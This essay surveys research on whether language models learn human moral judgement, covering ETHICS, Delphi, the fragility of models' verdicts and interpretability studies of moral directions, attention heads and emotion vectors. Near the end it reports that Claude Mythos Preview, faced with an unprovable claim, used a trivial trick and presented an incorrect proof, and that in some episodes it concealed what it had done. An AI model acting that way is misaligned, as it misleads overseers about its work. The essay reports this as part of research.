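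Hendrycks and colleagues wanted cases with clear answers, so for most topics they had five more workers judge each item and kept it only if at least four agreed. The longer stories about everyday conduct came from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers kept a story only if at least 100 people had voted on it and 95% of them agreed.

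The early scores look low partly because of how the researchers scored answers. On justice, a model got credit only if it answered every item in a group of related items correctly. With four yes-or-no items in a group, random guessing gets the whole group right (1/2)⁴ of the time, or about 6%. The best model, ALBERT-xxlarge, got 59.9% of the groups right. If its errors were independent, it would have answered about 88% of individual items correctly, since 0.88⁴ is about 0.60.

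RoBERTa-large scored 90.4% on everyday morality, where each item counted separately. Both models had trained on thousands of labelled ETHICS examples before the test, so their scores reflect that training as well as pretraining. The base model GPT-3, which saw at most 32 examples in its prompt, scored 73.3%.

Some of this success required very little understanding. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested a system that averages the numerical codes of a story's words, ignoring their order, so it cannot tell who did what to whom. It scored 62.9% on everyday morality, against 50% for guessing. They then built a harder test by training two small relatives of BERT and keeping the items those models got most wrong. BERT's score fell from 86.5% to 48.7%, partly because the items were selected for being hard for similar models. GPT-3's score fell only to 66.0%, which suggests that it relied less on the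 cues BERT used.

Changing a single word could also change a verdict. BERT assigned a 37% probability of clear wrongdoing when the narrator "advised" a woman to be sterilised to improve the gene pool, and 63% when the narrator "commanded" it. In a similar sentence, changing the woman's name from Lauren to Ruth lowered the probability from 55% to 46%. RoBERTa-large, trained to rate how pleasant situations are, rated the death of everyone on Earth as more pleasant than a severe car accident.

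More recent scores are higher, and some come from base models without any human labels. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. When they simply asked base models whether acts were wrong, Llama-3.1-8B was right on 65% of everyday cases and Mistral-7B on 67%. They then used a method that searches for the set of labels the base model finds most predictable, by maximising

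Σ log P(label of case i | case i, the labels of all the other cases)

while penalising contradictions. The labels it found matched the human ones 86% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 96% of the time for Mistral-7B.

This is some of the best accuracy-based evidence that pretraining teaches a general distinction resembling people's moral verdicts. The search used no human answers, yet the way it sorted the cases largely agreed with them. However, it could also find any other prominent distinction that runs through the cases, just as the probes in the film-review experiment picked up Alice's opinion. If most of the wrong acts in the set also sound unpleasant, sorting them by how unpleasant they sound would score well. The method did much worse at comparing how pleasant two situations were, with both of these models reaching only 60%.

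Even a score of 96% measures agreement with a particular group of people. When Hendrycks and colleagues asked English-speaking workers in India to judge the short everyday items, their majority verdicts matched the American labels 93.9% of the time. The researchers suspected that many of the mismatches came from unfamiliar idioms. Mistral-7B scored slightly higher on a different sample, but that doesn't show that it understands morality better than the Indian workers do.

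### Delphi's training data and its failures

Delphi's developers trained it on far more verdicts. Its training set, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains about 1.7 million crowd judgements, which the developers took from several earlier collections and rewrote into a common format. A typical item asks whether it's polite to quit a job with no notice. One of the earlier collections was the everyday-morality part of ETHICS, so a model's scores on the two sets are not independent evidence.

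According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Delphi handled small changes of context better than the models in the ETHICS study, and many people found its answers intuitive. But its success is weak evidence about pretraining, because it was trained on more than ten times as many labelled judgements as ETHICS contains. Alizadeh and colleagues provide better evidence of what base models know about the kind of judgements Delphi was trained on. On a sample from the Norm Bank, the base version of Llama-3.1-70B scored about 75% when asked directly, while the 8-billion-parameter version did little better than chance. With the label-searching method, all four models scored at least 81%.

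Delphi's developers also tested it for prejudice. They combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as that women have the right to equal pay, and checked whether the model affirmed them. Training on the Norm Bank, which included material intended to counter prejudice, did not eliminate Delphi's bias.

The test is ambiguous, however. A system may reject "Poor people have the right to own property" because of contempt for poor people, or because some places deny them this right. Alizadeh and colleagues found that their four models made significantly fewer errors when the statement said that people should have the right, so some of the apparent prejudice was probably a description of the world as it is.

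In their 2025 account in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Delphi's developers describe the Norm Bank as a record of what its contributors thought, not a standard of conduct. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports criticism that the developers nevertheless presented Delphi as a possible future source of moral judgement.

### A correlation of 0.95 and a change of wording

In 2023, Dillion and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and people's average ratings. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of ratings rise and fall together along a straight line, not that they are equal. If people rate four acts −2, −1, 1 and 2 and a model rates them −4, −2, 2 and 4, the correlation is 1, although the two sets differ by 1.5 points on average.

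Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment in which Matthew Grizzard compared two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 situations with those of 940 people. The models' ratings were highly correlated with the human ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the situations.

Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested whether models' ratings would still correlate with people's when the meaning of a scenario changed. They changed a few words in each of 30 scenarios so that the act became morally different. For example, a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners became a campaign to release rightfully convicted ones. They randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).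 Four models rated both sets ten times. One of the models, Centaur, is a version of Llama trained further to imitate participants in psychology experiments.

| Rater | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
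| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

The correlation fell by 0.51 for GPT-3.5 but by only 0.35 for Llama. GPT-4o-mini changed its ratings least. It rated the campaign for rightfully convicted prisoners 3.81, almost the same as its rating of the original, while people's average fell from 2.6 to −1.35. It also gave −3.8 to someone who took a shortcut and −3.9 to someone who "ran on the course during the marathon in order to win".

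A near-perfect correlation on the original scenarios required little more than telling good acts from bad ones, because people's average ratings were nearly all close to +3 or −3. On 23 of those scenarios, a rater who gave +4 to every good act and −4 to every bad one would have a correlation of 0.99 with people's averages.

The lower correlations on the reworded scenarios also need to be interpreted with some care. People's average ratings varied less across these scenarios, which tends to lower a correlation even when a model's errors are no larger. Some of the new sentences were absurd, such as one about rescuing a tree from an injured kitten, and a model might reasonably have taken them for mistakes, despite instructions to the contrary. But neither point explains the results for the marathon runner or the prisoners. GPT-4o-mini's verdict stayed the same when the meaning changed but the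 vocabulary didn't, which is close to what we would expect under the imitation hypothesis. Llama and Centaur changed their ratings about half as much as people did, so they were responding to some of the difference in meaning.

### Verdicts that change when the facts do not

A model can also fail by changing its verdict when nothing relevant has changed. Kilov and colleagues cite earlier work by Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman, in which models that had done better than people on ethics tests reversed their verdicts after rewordings that kept the moral content. In the study *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, an early version of ChatGPT argued for sacrificing one life to save five under one wording of the question and against it under another.

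van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured this on a larger scale. They took 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?" and had another model alter them, then asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B who was at fault. Small surface edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts. The models disagreed with themselves on 4–13% of cases when asked the same question again, so most of that 7.5% was probably ordinary variation. A system that relied on stray words should have been more easily disturbed.

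Changing the point of view had a much larger effect. When the researchers rewrote posts as third-person stories, or as first-person accounts without the forum's usual phrases, 24.3% of verdicts changed. Adding a remark that other people blamed the narrator made the models blame the narrator more. The models often blamed narrators more when they insisted that they had done nothing wrong, too.

These effects are consistent with a model that predicts how readers would react. Readers may be suspicious of someone who insists too strongly on their innocence, and they may learn more about a narrator from a confession than from a neutral summary. The verdicts changed most easily when the original verdict was that nobody was at fault, and people would probably waver in those cases too.

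The format of the question mattered even more, and readers' opinions seem a less plausible explanation for that. Asking for the explanation before the verdict, or moving the instructions to another part of the prompt, left only 67.6% agreement between formats. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva included a format with no instructions, only 35.7% of verdicts were the same in all three formats. Part of that last drop may be measurement error, because another model had to sort the free-form replies into five categories, and two human annotators agreed on the category only 66.1% of the time.

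Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short, irrelevant descriptions before moral questions. The descriptions were pleasant (such as a picnic), neutral (such as getting ready for work) or unpleasant (such as a foul smell). In cases with an obviously right choice, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant descriptions lowered Llama-3.2-3B's probability of making that choice by an average of 30 percentage points. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help.

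Most of that 30-point drop had little to do with unpleasantness, because unpleasant descriptions lowered the probability of the right choice by at most 9 points relative to neutral ones in any model. Extra text of any kind apparently affected Llama-3.2-3B's choices. But mood clearly mattered in another test, in which Gemma-3-4B judged everyday acts from the Norm Bank. Unpleasant descriptions raised the probability of "wrong" by 53 points compared with neutral ones.

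Three of the four models that Shaw and colleagues tested had only 3 or 4 billion parameters, and the effects were consistently smaller on the fourth, GPT-4.1. The findings are also mostly about assistants. In some comparisons, the instruction-tuned version was more sensitive than the base version, so post-training may cause some of the instability.

### The reply that people are inconsistent too

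People's moral behaviour also depends on circumstances that seem irrelevant. Shaw and colleagues mention experiments in which shoppers were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and people were less helpful amid lawnmower noise. Critics dispute some of this research, and it measured helpfulness rather than moral judgement. But if people's verdicts are also unstable, unstable verdicts from a model do not by themselves show that it lacks a concept of good and bad.

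Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, found that framing affected the judgements of both people and models. They gave 30 people and two models from the GPT-3.5 family a set of dilemmas, many about sacrificing one person to save several. Both groups were more willing to approve the sacrifice when it meant diverting a runaway trolley than when it meant pushing someone off a bridge. The difference in average approval was 0.69 times the spread of answers for people, and 2.23 and 12.11 times the spread for the two models. These figures exaggerate the contrast between people and models, because a model's repeated answers vary less than different people's answers.

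The human-judgement hypothesis predicts that a model will share people's sensitivity to framing. This sensitivity is harder to explain if models have learned goodness itself, unless pushing someone really is worse than diverting a trolley, as many philosophers believe.

The reply does not work for the models that Schröder and colleagues tested, because people rated the same reworded scenarios and their ratings changed much more than the models' did. It is a stronger objection to the studies of fragility and distractors, which did not ask people to judge the altered versions. To find out how much of a model's instability matches people's, researchers would have to compare how the verdicts of each change, case by case. If rewriting a confession as a neutral summary reverses a quarter of people's verdicts and a similar share of the model's, mostly in the same cases, then the model is predicting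 people well. I would be surprised if people's verdicts depended as much on where the instructions appear.

### What a moral Turing test measures

Garcia and colleagues also tested whether people could tell the models' answers from human ones. They showed the collected answers, with the reasons given for each, to 153 new participants and paid them for each source they identified correctly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants were right 64% of the time when the choice was between people and the older model, and 71% when it was between people and the newer one.

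Detection stayed below 75%, but this is little evidence of how the models reached their verdicts. Participants' guesses depended on the length of an answer, typing errors and the use of words like "I". A model could therefore go from failing to passing by making more typing errors, without any change in its moral judgement. Participants also agreed less with answers they believed came from a machine, whether or not that belief was correct. Yet in dilemmas like the one on the bridge, they agreed with the models' answers more than with the human ones.

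Ratings of quality have a similar problem. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations without knowing which were by GPT-4 and which were by people. The study used only ten pairs of answers, and the human ones came from university undergraduates. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the model's higher ratings to its style.

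### Why accuracy cannot decide between the views

The labels in all these tests are human judgements. Suppose people are wrong about 5 cases in 100. A model that always recognises what is good would then score 95%, lower than the 100% scored by a model that perfectly predicts people's judgements. Kilov and colleagues similarly point out that a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic problems would reproduce their mistakes, such as those caused by believing that division always makes numbers smaller.

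Removing contested cases, as Hendrycks and colleagues did, makes the labels more reliable, but the three hypotheses mostly predict the same verdicts on the cases that remain, such as kicking a dog.

Majority labels can contradict one another. Suppose three people agree that Omar wronged a friend by missing her wedding if he had promised to come and had no good excuse, and not otherwise. Ana thinks he promised and had no good excuse. Ben thinks he promised but had a good excuse, and Cleo thinks he had no good excuse but never promised. Most think he promised, and most think he had no good excuse, but only Ana thinks he wronged his friend. A model that matched the majority on all three questions would give inconsistent answers. Snoswell and colleagues cite this kind of inconsistency as one reason to doubt that a crowd's verdicts can serve as moral truth.

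Models may also have seen the answers during training. ETHICS has been public since 2020, and many posts from "Am I the Asshole?" appear online next to the readers' verdicts. A model that had memorised half the answers and got 70% of the rest right would score 85%. To reduce this risk, van Nuenen and Sachdeva used posts from early 2025, and Kilov and colleagues wrote new cases from an unpublished collection, removing morally loaded words.

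The results of Kilov and colleagues suggest that familiar cases make models look moderately better than they are. Raters' choices imply that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had about a 53% chance of beating a member of the public at identifying what mattered morally in published cases, and about a 41% chance in new ones. The researchers had selected the best of several human answers to each case, so the models were compared with better answers than the average person would give. Professional philosophers did no better than the public.

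Snoswell and colleagues found that 52 of the 69 papers they surveyed compared models' answers with a reference standard. None tested whether the reasons a model gave had produced its verdict. Snoswell and colleagues would rather ask whether a model's verdicts fall within the range that reasonable people accept, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether it gives good reasons. These tests could expose an imitator that measuring accuracy would not, but they still depend on what people consider reasonable.

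### A test that could tell imitation from judgement

A more decisive test would use new cases in which the wording suggests one verdict and the reasons support the other. Suppose Ines takes an old man's car keys. In one version, his eyesight has failed, and months ago he made her promise to take them when it did. In another, she plans to sell the car and keep the money. A writer can describe either version harshly, with Ines snatching the keys from his trembling hand while he shouts, or gently, with her squeezing his hand and slipping the keys into her pocket.

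This gives four stories. For each one, the table shows made-up probabilities of "wrong" from a system that matches phrases and from one that has a concept of what people count as wrong.

| Story | Phrase matching | Concept of human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle wording, keeping the promise | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Harsh wording, keeping the promise | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Gentle wording, selling the car | 0.30 | 0.90 |
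| Harsh wording, selling the car | 0.90 | 0.95 |

To measure the effect of wording, researchers would subtract the probability for the gentle wording from the probability for the harsh wording, for each motive, and average the two differences. The result is 0.60 for the phrase matcher and about 0.08 for the other system. The effect of motive, measured the same way, is 0.10 for the phrase matcher and about 0.78 for the other system. All four stories are necessary because a model that had only learned to distrust gentle descriptions would do well on the theft and badly on the kept promise.

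People would also have to judge the stories, with each person seeing only one version. Snatching keys from a frightened man is a little unkind even for a good reason, so the wording should have some effect on judgements, and people's ratings would show how much. Researchers could check that the wording is misleading by running the word-averaging system from the ETHICS study on the stories. If it judges the mismatched ones correctly, their vocabulary still reveals the right answer.

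The sentences should also be natural, so that a model is less likely to treat an odd word as a mistake. The decisive fact should appear among ordinary details, not at the end. For a base model, researchers should use several phrasings to introduce the verdict, since one format alone might produce the result.

Even a large effect of reasons across hundreds of such stories would not show whether the model has a concept of human judgement or a grasp of goodness. To test that, researchers would need stories that most people misjudge at first because of gentle wording, but judge differently once someone points out the decisive fact. They could then see whether the model gives the first verdict or the corrected one.

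## What separates good from bad inside the model

Researchers cannot tell from accuracy which of the three hypotheses is right, so they have also looked for the parts of a model that separate good from bad. The main question is whether the model's judgements on different subjects, such as theft and rudeness, depend on the same parts.

### From word lists to a "moral direction"

The search began with programs that turn a whole sentence into one list of numbers, called an embedding. Related sentences get embeddings that point in similar directions, and the usual measure of their similarity is the cosine,

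cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

It is 1 when a and b point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

In 2019, Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues, in *The Moral Choice Machine*, used this measure to get verdicts from a program that produces only embeddings. They embedded a question, such as "Should I murder people?", along with the answers "Yes, I should" and "No, I should not", and calculated

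bias = cos(yes, question) − cos(no, question)

A negative result means the question lies closer to the refusal. The results were averaged over ten forms of question, including "Is it okay to…?" and "Is it polite to…?"

To find actions to test, the researchers used a separate word-embedding model, trained on news articles, to rank verbs by how close they were to general positive and negative words. The fifty most positive verbs included "thank", "cherish", "brunch" and "snuggle", and the fifty most negative included "murder", "slander", "miscount" and "stink". The two methods largely agreed on which verbs were positive and which were negative, although they relied on different training text. But the agreement was partly about what is pleasant, since verbs like "brunch" describe something enjoyable and not a moral duty.

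In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021), Schramowski, Turan and colleagues then looked for a single direction in BERT that would score any action. They chose verbs ranging from good to bad, such as "help" and "steal", put each into several questions and averaged the embeddings of each verb's questions. They then used principal component analysis to find the line along which the verbs varied most. A new phrase with embedding u gets the score u · m, where m is a vector of length 1 along that line. The researchers rescaled the scores so that "kill people" got −1.

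These scores had correlations of 0.78 and 0.79 with the yes-or-no answers of 29 students and 234 online participants to questions about the same actions. The scores also varied somewhat with context, with 0.4 for killing time and −1.0 for killing people. Using the direction to choose the morally better sentence in 966 pairs of similar sentences from ETHICS gave the right answer 84% of the time. One pair contrasted hiding during a game of hide and seek with hiding from a woman the narrator had cheated on.

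Other scores were clearly wrong. "Eating meat" scored −0.6, nearly as low as "eating humans", although the students were evenly split on eating meat and most online participants approved of it. "Helping old people" scored only 0.1.

The direction the researchers found depended partly on the verbs they chose. If half the verbs are admirable and half are terrible, the difference between good and bad will be one of the main differences among them. When Schramowski and colleagues used random verbs instead, the resulting direction correlated only moderately with people's answers, or not at all. Still, the direction from the chosen verbs worked on hundreds of sentences that weren't used to find it, so the embeddings must have contained usable information about what people approve of.

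This does not establish that BERT used that information, because the researchers did not change BERT's activations to see what would happen. They used the scores to filter the output of another model, GPT-2, which cut the chance of at least one toxic continuation of a toxic prompt from 87% to 29%. Their embeddings also came from a version of BERT trained further to compare sentences, so the result does not reflect pretraining alone. Schramowski and colleagues say that such models do not show what is actually right or wrong.

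### Three explanations for a "moral" component

A component that separates good conduct from bad may not be specific to morality. Suppose a model reads "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" and continues with "wrong". A component that affects this answer could be responding to the prompt's moral subject, its invitation to judge someone's conduct, or the word "morally".

Liga and colleagues distinguished between the three explanations using 227 pairs of short phrases. The phrases in each pair differ by one to three tokens, and one is better than the other by some standard.

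| Standard | Pairs | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 80 | Comforting a crying child | Mocking a crying child |
| Prudence | 37 | Inspecting the tent before a trip | Forgetting the tent before a trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting the host at a party | Avoiding the host at a party |
| Taste | 24 | Trimming a mansion's hedges | Hacking a mansion's hedges |
| Evidence | 24 | Verifying a surprising statistic | Trusting a surprising statistic |
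| None (nobody's conduct) | 40 | The harvest after steady rain | The harvest after severe drought |

Five people rated the pairs without knowing what the researchers had intended. On a scale from 0 to 3, they gave the moral pairs an average moral rating of 2.8 and the pairs about other norms 0.2.

The researchers tested seven base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and the instruction-tuned version of each. Every prompt began with two example sentences, one calling a sunny day good and the other calling a flat tyre bad. Then came the phrase being tested, followed by either "is morally" or just "is". They added up the probabilities of 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable", and subtracted those of 14 negative ones, such as "wrong". The difference in score between the two versions of a phrase measures the model's preference for the better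 one.

They then looked for the attention heads behind this preference. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, and even the smallest Llama model they tested has 512. They measured each head's effect by running the model on the worse version, replacing that head's output with its output from the better version, and recording how far the score moved.

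Comparing effects directly can be very misleading. In the smallest Llama, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger effects on moral pairs than on the neutral pairs of an earlier set, which would make nearly the whole network look moral. The real reason was that almost every head had larger effects on the moral prompts. Liga and colleagues therefore calculated each head's share of the total effect on a pair:

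share of head h = |effect of h| ÷ Σ |effect of each head|

If one head moves the score by 0.03 and the effects of all the heads add up to 0.60, that head's share is 0.05. Doubling every effect leaves the share unchanged.

The researchers had used the earlier set to pick the ten heads in each model that looked most specific to morality. They divided these heads' average share on the new moral pairs by their average share on the pairs about other norms, so heads that specialised in morality would have a ratio well above 1. Over the 14 models, the average ratio was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). Both intervals fall between 0.8 and 1.25, the range the researchers had decided in advance was too close to 1 to matter.

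The heads therefore contributed as much to the verdict on hacking at a hedge as to the one on mocking a child. Without the word "morally" in the prompt, they still had four to five times the share of ten random heads, so they were not just responding to that word. Choosing different heads made little difference. With "morally" in the prompt, heads selected on half of the new moral pairs had a ratio of 1.04 on the other half.

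### Removing the shared heads

To measure how much the models depended on these heads, Liga and colleagues replaced the heads' output with its average, which removes information specific to a particular phrase. With "morally" in the prompt, this reduced the typical model's preference by 23% on moral pairs and 28% on the other norms.

They repeated the test on 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, which they had not written. Removing the heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37–39%, while removing ten random heads reduced it by 1–3%. More than half of the difference remained, so other components must also contribute to it.

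Steering gave a similar result. The researchers calculated a direction from the better and worse versions of the pairs about prudence, etiquette, taste and evidence, leaving out the moral pairs. Adding this direction to the activations also raised the scores of moral phrases in all 14 models.

These results fit the human-judgement hypothesis better than a version of the imitation hypothesis in which each subject has its own associations. They would also fit a simpler mechanism that responds to the tone of a phrase. "Mocking" and "hacking" sound bad in almost any sentence, and the heads attended particularly to the words that differed between the two versions. A test that uses harsh words for kind acts, like the earlier car-key stories, would help distinguish a response to tone from a judgement of the act. The experiment also cannot test whether models track goodness itself, because people's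 opinions determined which version counted as better.

The heads responded to more than conduct. They accounted for about a fifth more of the effect on pairs about prudence, manners and the other non-moral norms than on pairs about things, such as harvests. To find out why, the researchers wrote further pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person but nobody is to blame, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads' share on these pairs was the same as on the pairs about conduct. The heads therefore seem to respond to whether things go well or badly for someone, even when nobody has done anything wrong.

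The researchers also tested whether the heads matter only for producing words of praise and blame. They labelled the two versions of a pair A and B and had the model complete "I choose Option". The typical model chose the better version in 90% of pairs. Removing the heads weakened this preference by 24% on moral pairs, compared with 5% for random heads. But removing the heads weakened the preference more than removing any random set did in only six of the 14 models, and it strengthened the preference in two instruction-tuned models. In many models, other components may guide the choice.

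### Telling one kind of wrong from another

Models can tell a cruel act from a rude one, even if they use a shared mechanism to judge both. When Liga and colleagues asked models to complete phrases followed by "is a matter of", the models favoured the human raters' chosen standard 81–92% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

Some of these comparisons used near-identical phrases, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt, which endangers someone else, and driving off without fastening your own, which endangers only you. A classifier trained on other pairs identified the moral case from the model's activations in 90% of such comparisons.

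The information influenced verdicts only slightly. In eight of the smaller models, the researchers removed or exchanged the direction associated with moral words. In seven of them, this weakened the preference on moral pairs by 2–11% and had less effect, or none, on other pairs. This arrangement is compatible with Geach's point that the standard for "good" depends on the noun, because a model could compute separately what makes a hedge or a guest good, then use the same mechanism to produce the verdict.

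According to Moral Foundations Theory in psychology, people's moral judgements draw on distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) looked for all six in three base models from the OLMo family. For each concern, he trained a probe to distinguish sentences about it from neutral sentences of similar structure, then measured the cosines between the six resulting directions.

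In the smallest model, the average cosine between the six directions was 0.26, so they were distinct but had something in common. The cosines would be close to 1 if the model had only a general signal for moral subjects, and close to 0 if the concerns had nothing in common. Six non-moral probes, for properties such as tense, topic and grammaticality, had an average cosine of only 0.013.

The comparison probably exaggerates how special morality is. Tense and topic have little to do with each other, whereas betrayal, cruelty and oppression are all upsetting, and Reblitz-Richardson says he has not ruled out emotional charge as what they share. A comparison with six kinds of accident or illness would be a stricter test, because those are upsetting too. His probes also separate moral subjects from neutral ones, rather than good conduct from bad.

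The samples were also small. Each probe had 2,049 parameters and was trained on 32 pairs of sentences. Repeating the training on resampled pairs gave reasonably stable directions from the seventh layer onwards, but the accuracy figures are rough, because a perfect score on 16 test sentences is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%. Directions calculated from an independent set of vignettes matched his only weakly, with cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.21.

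The study's most useful evidence about pretraining is its record of how the directions developed. Before training, the average cosine was 0.06 and the probes did no better than chance. By step 5,000, the cosine had risen to 0.34 and the probes were 97% accurate. The cosine then fell slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000 as the directions became more distinct. Training on prediction alone produced this structure, well before any post-training. But Reblitz-Richardson did not intervene on the directions, so the models may not use them.

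Yu and colleagues did intervene, in a study of seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions. For each of five moral concerns, they computed a direction by averaging the activations for about 200 scenarios and subtracting the average for contrasting scenarios, including breaches of mere convention. They tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern, without showing the models the labels. The directions detected all five concerns in all seven base models. Some signals were faint, since the study's lower bound allows for cases where a post about the concern outscores a comparison post only slightly more than 55% of the time.

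Adding one of these directions to a model's activations changed its answers to a standard moral questionnaire, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, the change grew in proportion to the amount added. Yu and colleagues conclude that language models are "not merely stochastic parrots mimicking moral language", a stochastic parrot being a system that strings words together by probability without understanding them.

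The steering result is good evidence that the model has more than a store of unrelated phrases, because directions calculated from short scenarios changed its answers to differently worded questions. It is weaker evidence of moral judgement. A direction that made loyalty more prominent in the activations could raise agreement with statements about loyalty without affecting how the model evaluates a particular betrayal. The result is also compatible with Bender and Koller's argument that a system can organise words very well without knowing what they mean.

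### Words mistaken for concepts

Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to approximate a model's activations as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large learned collection. They can then label each feature by looking at the text that activates it. Liga and colleagues began with features that were much more active for moral prompts than for neutral ones. Researchers would usually label such features "moral".

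Most of the features responded to the word "morally". In one group of 91 features, the average activation on moral prompts was 0.150. Replacing the final "morally" with "typically" lowered it to 0.007, while adding "morally" to neutral prompts raised activation from 0.001 to 0.096. In the later test with the 227 pairs, phrases about subjects such as harvests activated the features at least 70% as strongly as moral phrases did, as long as they ended in "morally". The autoencoders captured little of the difference between the better and worse versions, so these results are a reason for caution in labelling features, not evidence that models lack moral content.

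The same problem affects studies of valence, the positive or negative side of an evaluation. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) had the assistant model Gemma-2-9B-it choose 1, 2 or 3 to win that many points. Some prompts said that choosing 3 would bring pain, and others that choosing 2 would bring pleasure. A probe could perfectly separate pain prompts from pleasure prompts within the first two layers. But the prompts contained the words "pain" and "pleasure", and a program that only counted words and word pairs also picked up much of the signal.

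Adding the direction from pain to pleasure made the model favour 2 over 3. But pleasure always went with 2 and pain with 3, so the direction may also have encoded which number the prompt had singled out.

Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, compared probes with word counts more systematically. In three instruction-tuned models, she found one direction for whether a question appealed to a rule or to consequences. She found another, almost unrelated direction for whether the right answer was "acceptable" or "unacceptable". Steering along the first direction also changed the models' verdicts.

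On test questions that used the training templates, the probe for rules and consequences was 100% accurate, and so were two programs that only counted words. Shi then wrote 32 questions with new phrasings. The word counters fell to 50% and 44%, and the probe fell to 59% (19 of 32), a score that random guessing would match or beat about one time in five. A list of hand-picked keywords got 75%. Shi therefore claims only that models are sensitive to the style of moral reasoning in a question, not that they have adopted a way of reasoning.

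A model might also react to a sentence's subject rather than to whether the news is good. Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, tested this with groups of three sentences, in which someone has been accepted for a PhD programme, has been rejected, or has received an email about it. He measured whether each sentence pushed the model's next word towards "congratulations" or towards words like "sorry". In three small instruction-tuned models, good news pushed the model one way and bad news the other in 69–85% of the groups. If a model reacted only to PhD programmes, both would push it the same way. But "accepted" and "rejected" are themselves positive and negative words, and Venkatesh suggests that the models may detect words like "rejected" in their early layers.

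Changing only a number avoids this problem. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with messages in which a user reports taking Tylenol for back pain. They varied the dose from safe to dangerous and left almost everything else unchanged. The activity of the model's emotion representations changed with the dose. The words were no more frightening at higher doses, so the model must have combined the number with what it had learned about the drug.

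### Pleasant, good and right

Sofroniew and colleagues computed a direction in the model's activations, which they call an emotion vector, for each of 171 emotions. They had the model write stories about characters experiencing each emotion, averaged its activations over those stories, and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text.

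The vectors correlated with the model's preferences. The researchers listed 64 activities and asked the model to choose between the two in each pair, presented in both orders. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to have high ratings (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to have low ones (−0.74).

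Steering with the vectors could affect the model's choices. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, those more strongly associated with high ratings also raised ratings more when added (a correlation of 0.85). Claude Sonnet 4.5 has been through post-training, which may be why it gives fraud a low rating. Sofroniew and colleagues expect that its representations of emotions come from pretraining, since representing how people feel helps a model predict what they will say next.

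Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the vectors may track situations rather than emotions. People running out of options often feel desperate, and writers describe such scenes in emotional language, so a vector calculated from stories about desperation would also pick up the shortage of options. The paper's examples come from Anthropic's tests of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. When the model tried to prove something unprovable, activation of its "desperate" vector rose, then fell as soon as the model settled on a trivial trick. Activation of the vectors for hope and satisfaction rose while it presented an incorrect proof.

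Peiris proposes choosing between the explanations by measuring the activation of the emotion vectors in episodes where the model concealed what it had done. Anthropic described these episodes using features for concealment and strategic manipulation, but did not report the emotion vectors. If those vectors' activation did not change while the concealment and manipulation features were active, a representation other than the emotions would be behind the behaviour.

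The two explanations have similar implications for what models have learned about good and bad. A model that knows which situations make people desperate has learned something general about people, whatever that knowledge is called. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) doubt that Claude has functional emotions, because real emotions reorganise attention and motivation over time. They think the vectors are better described as learned representations of what emotional concepts mean. A model would need such representations to predict human judgement.

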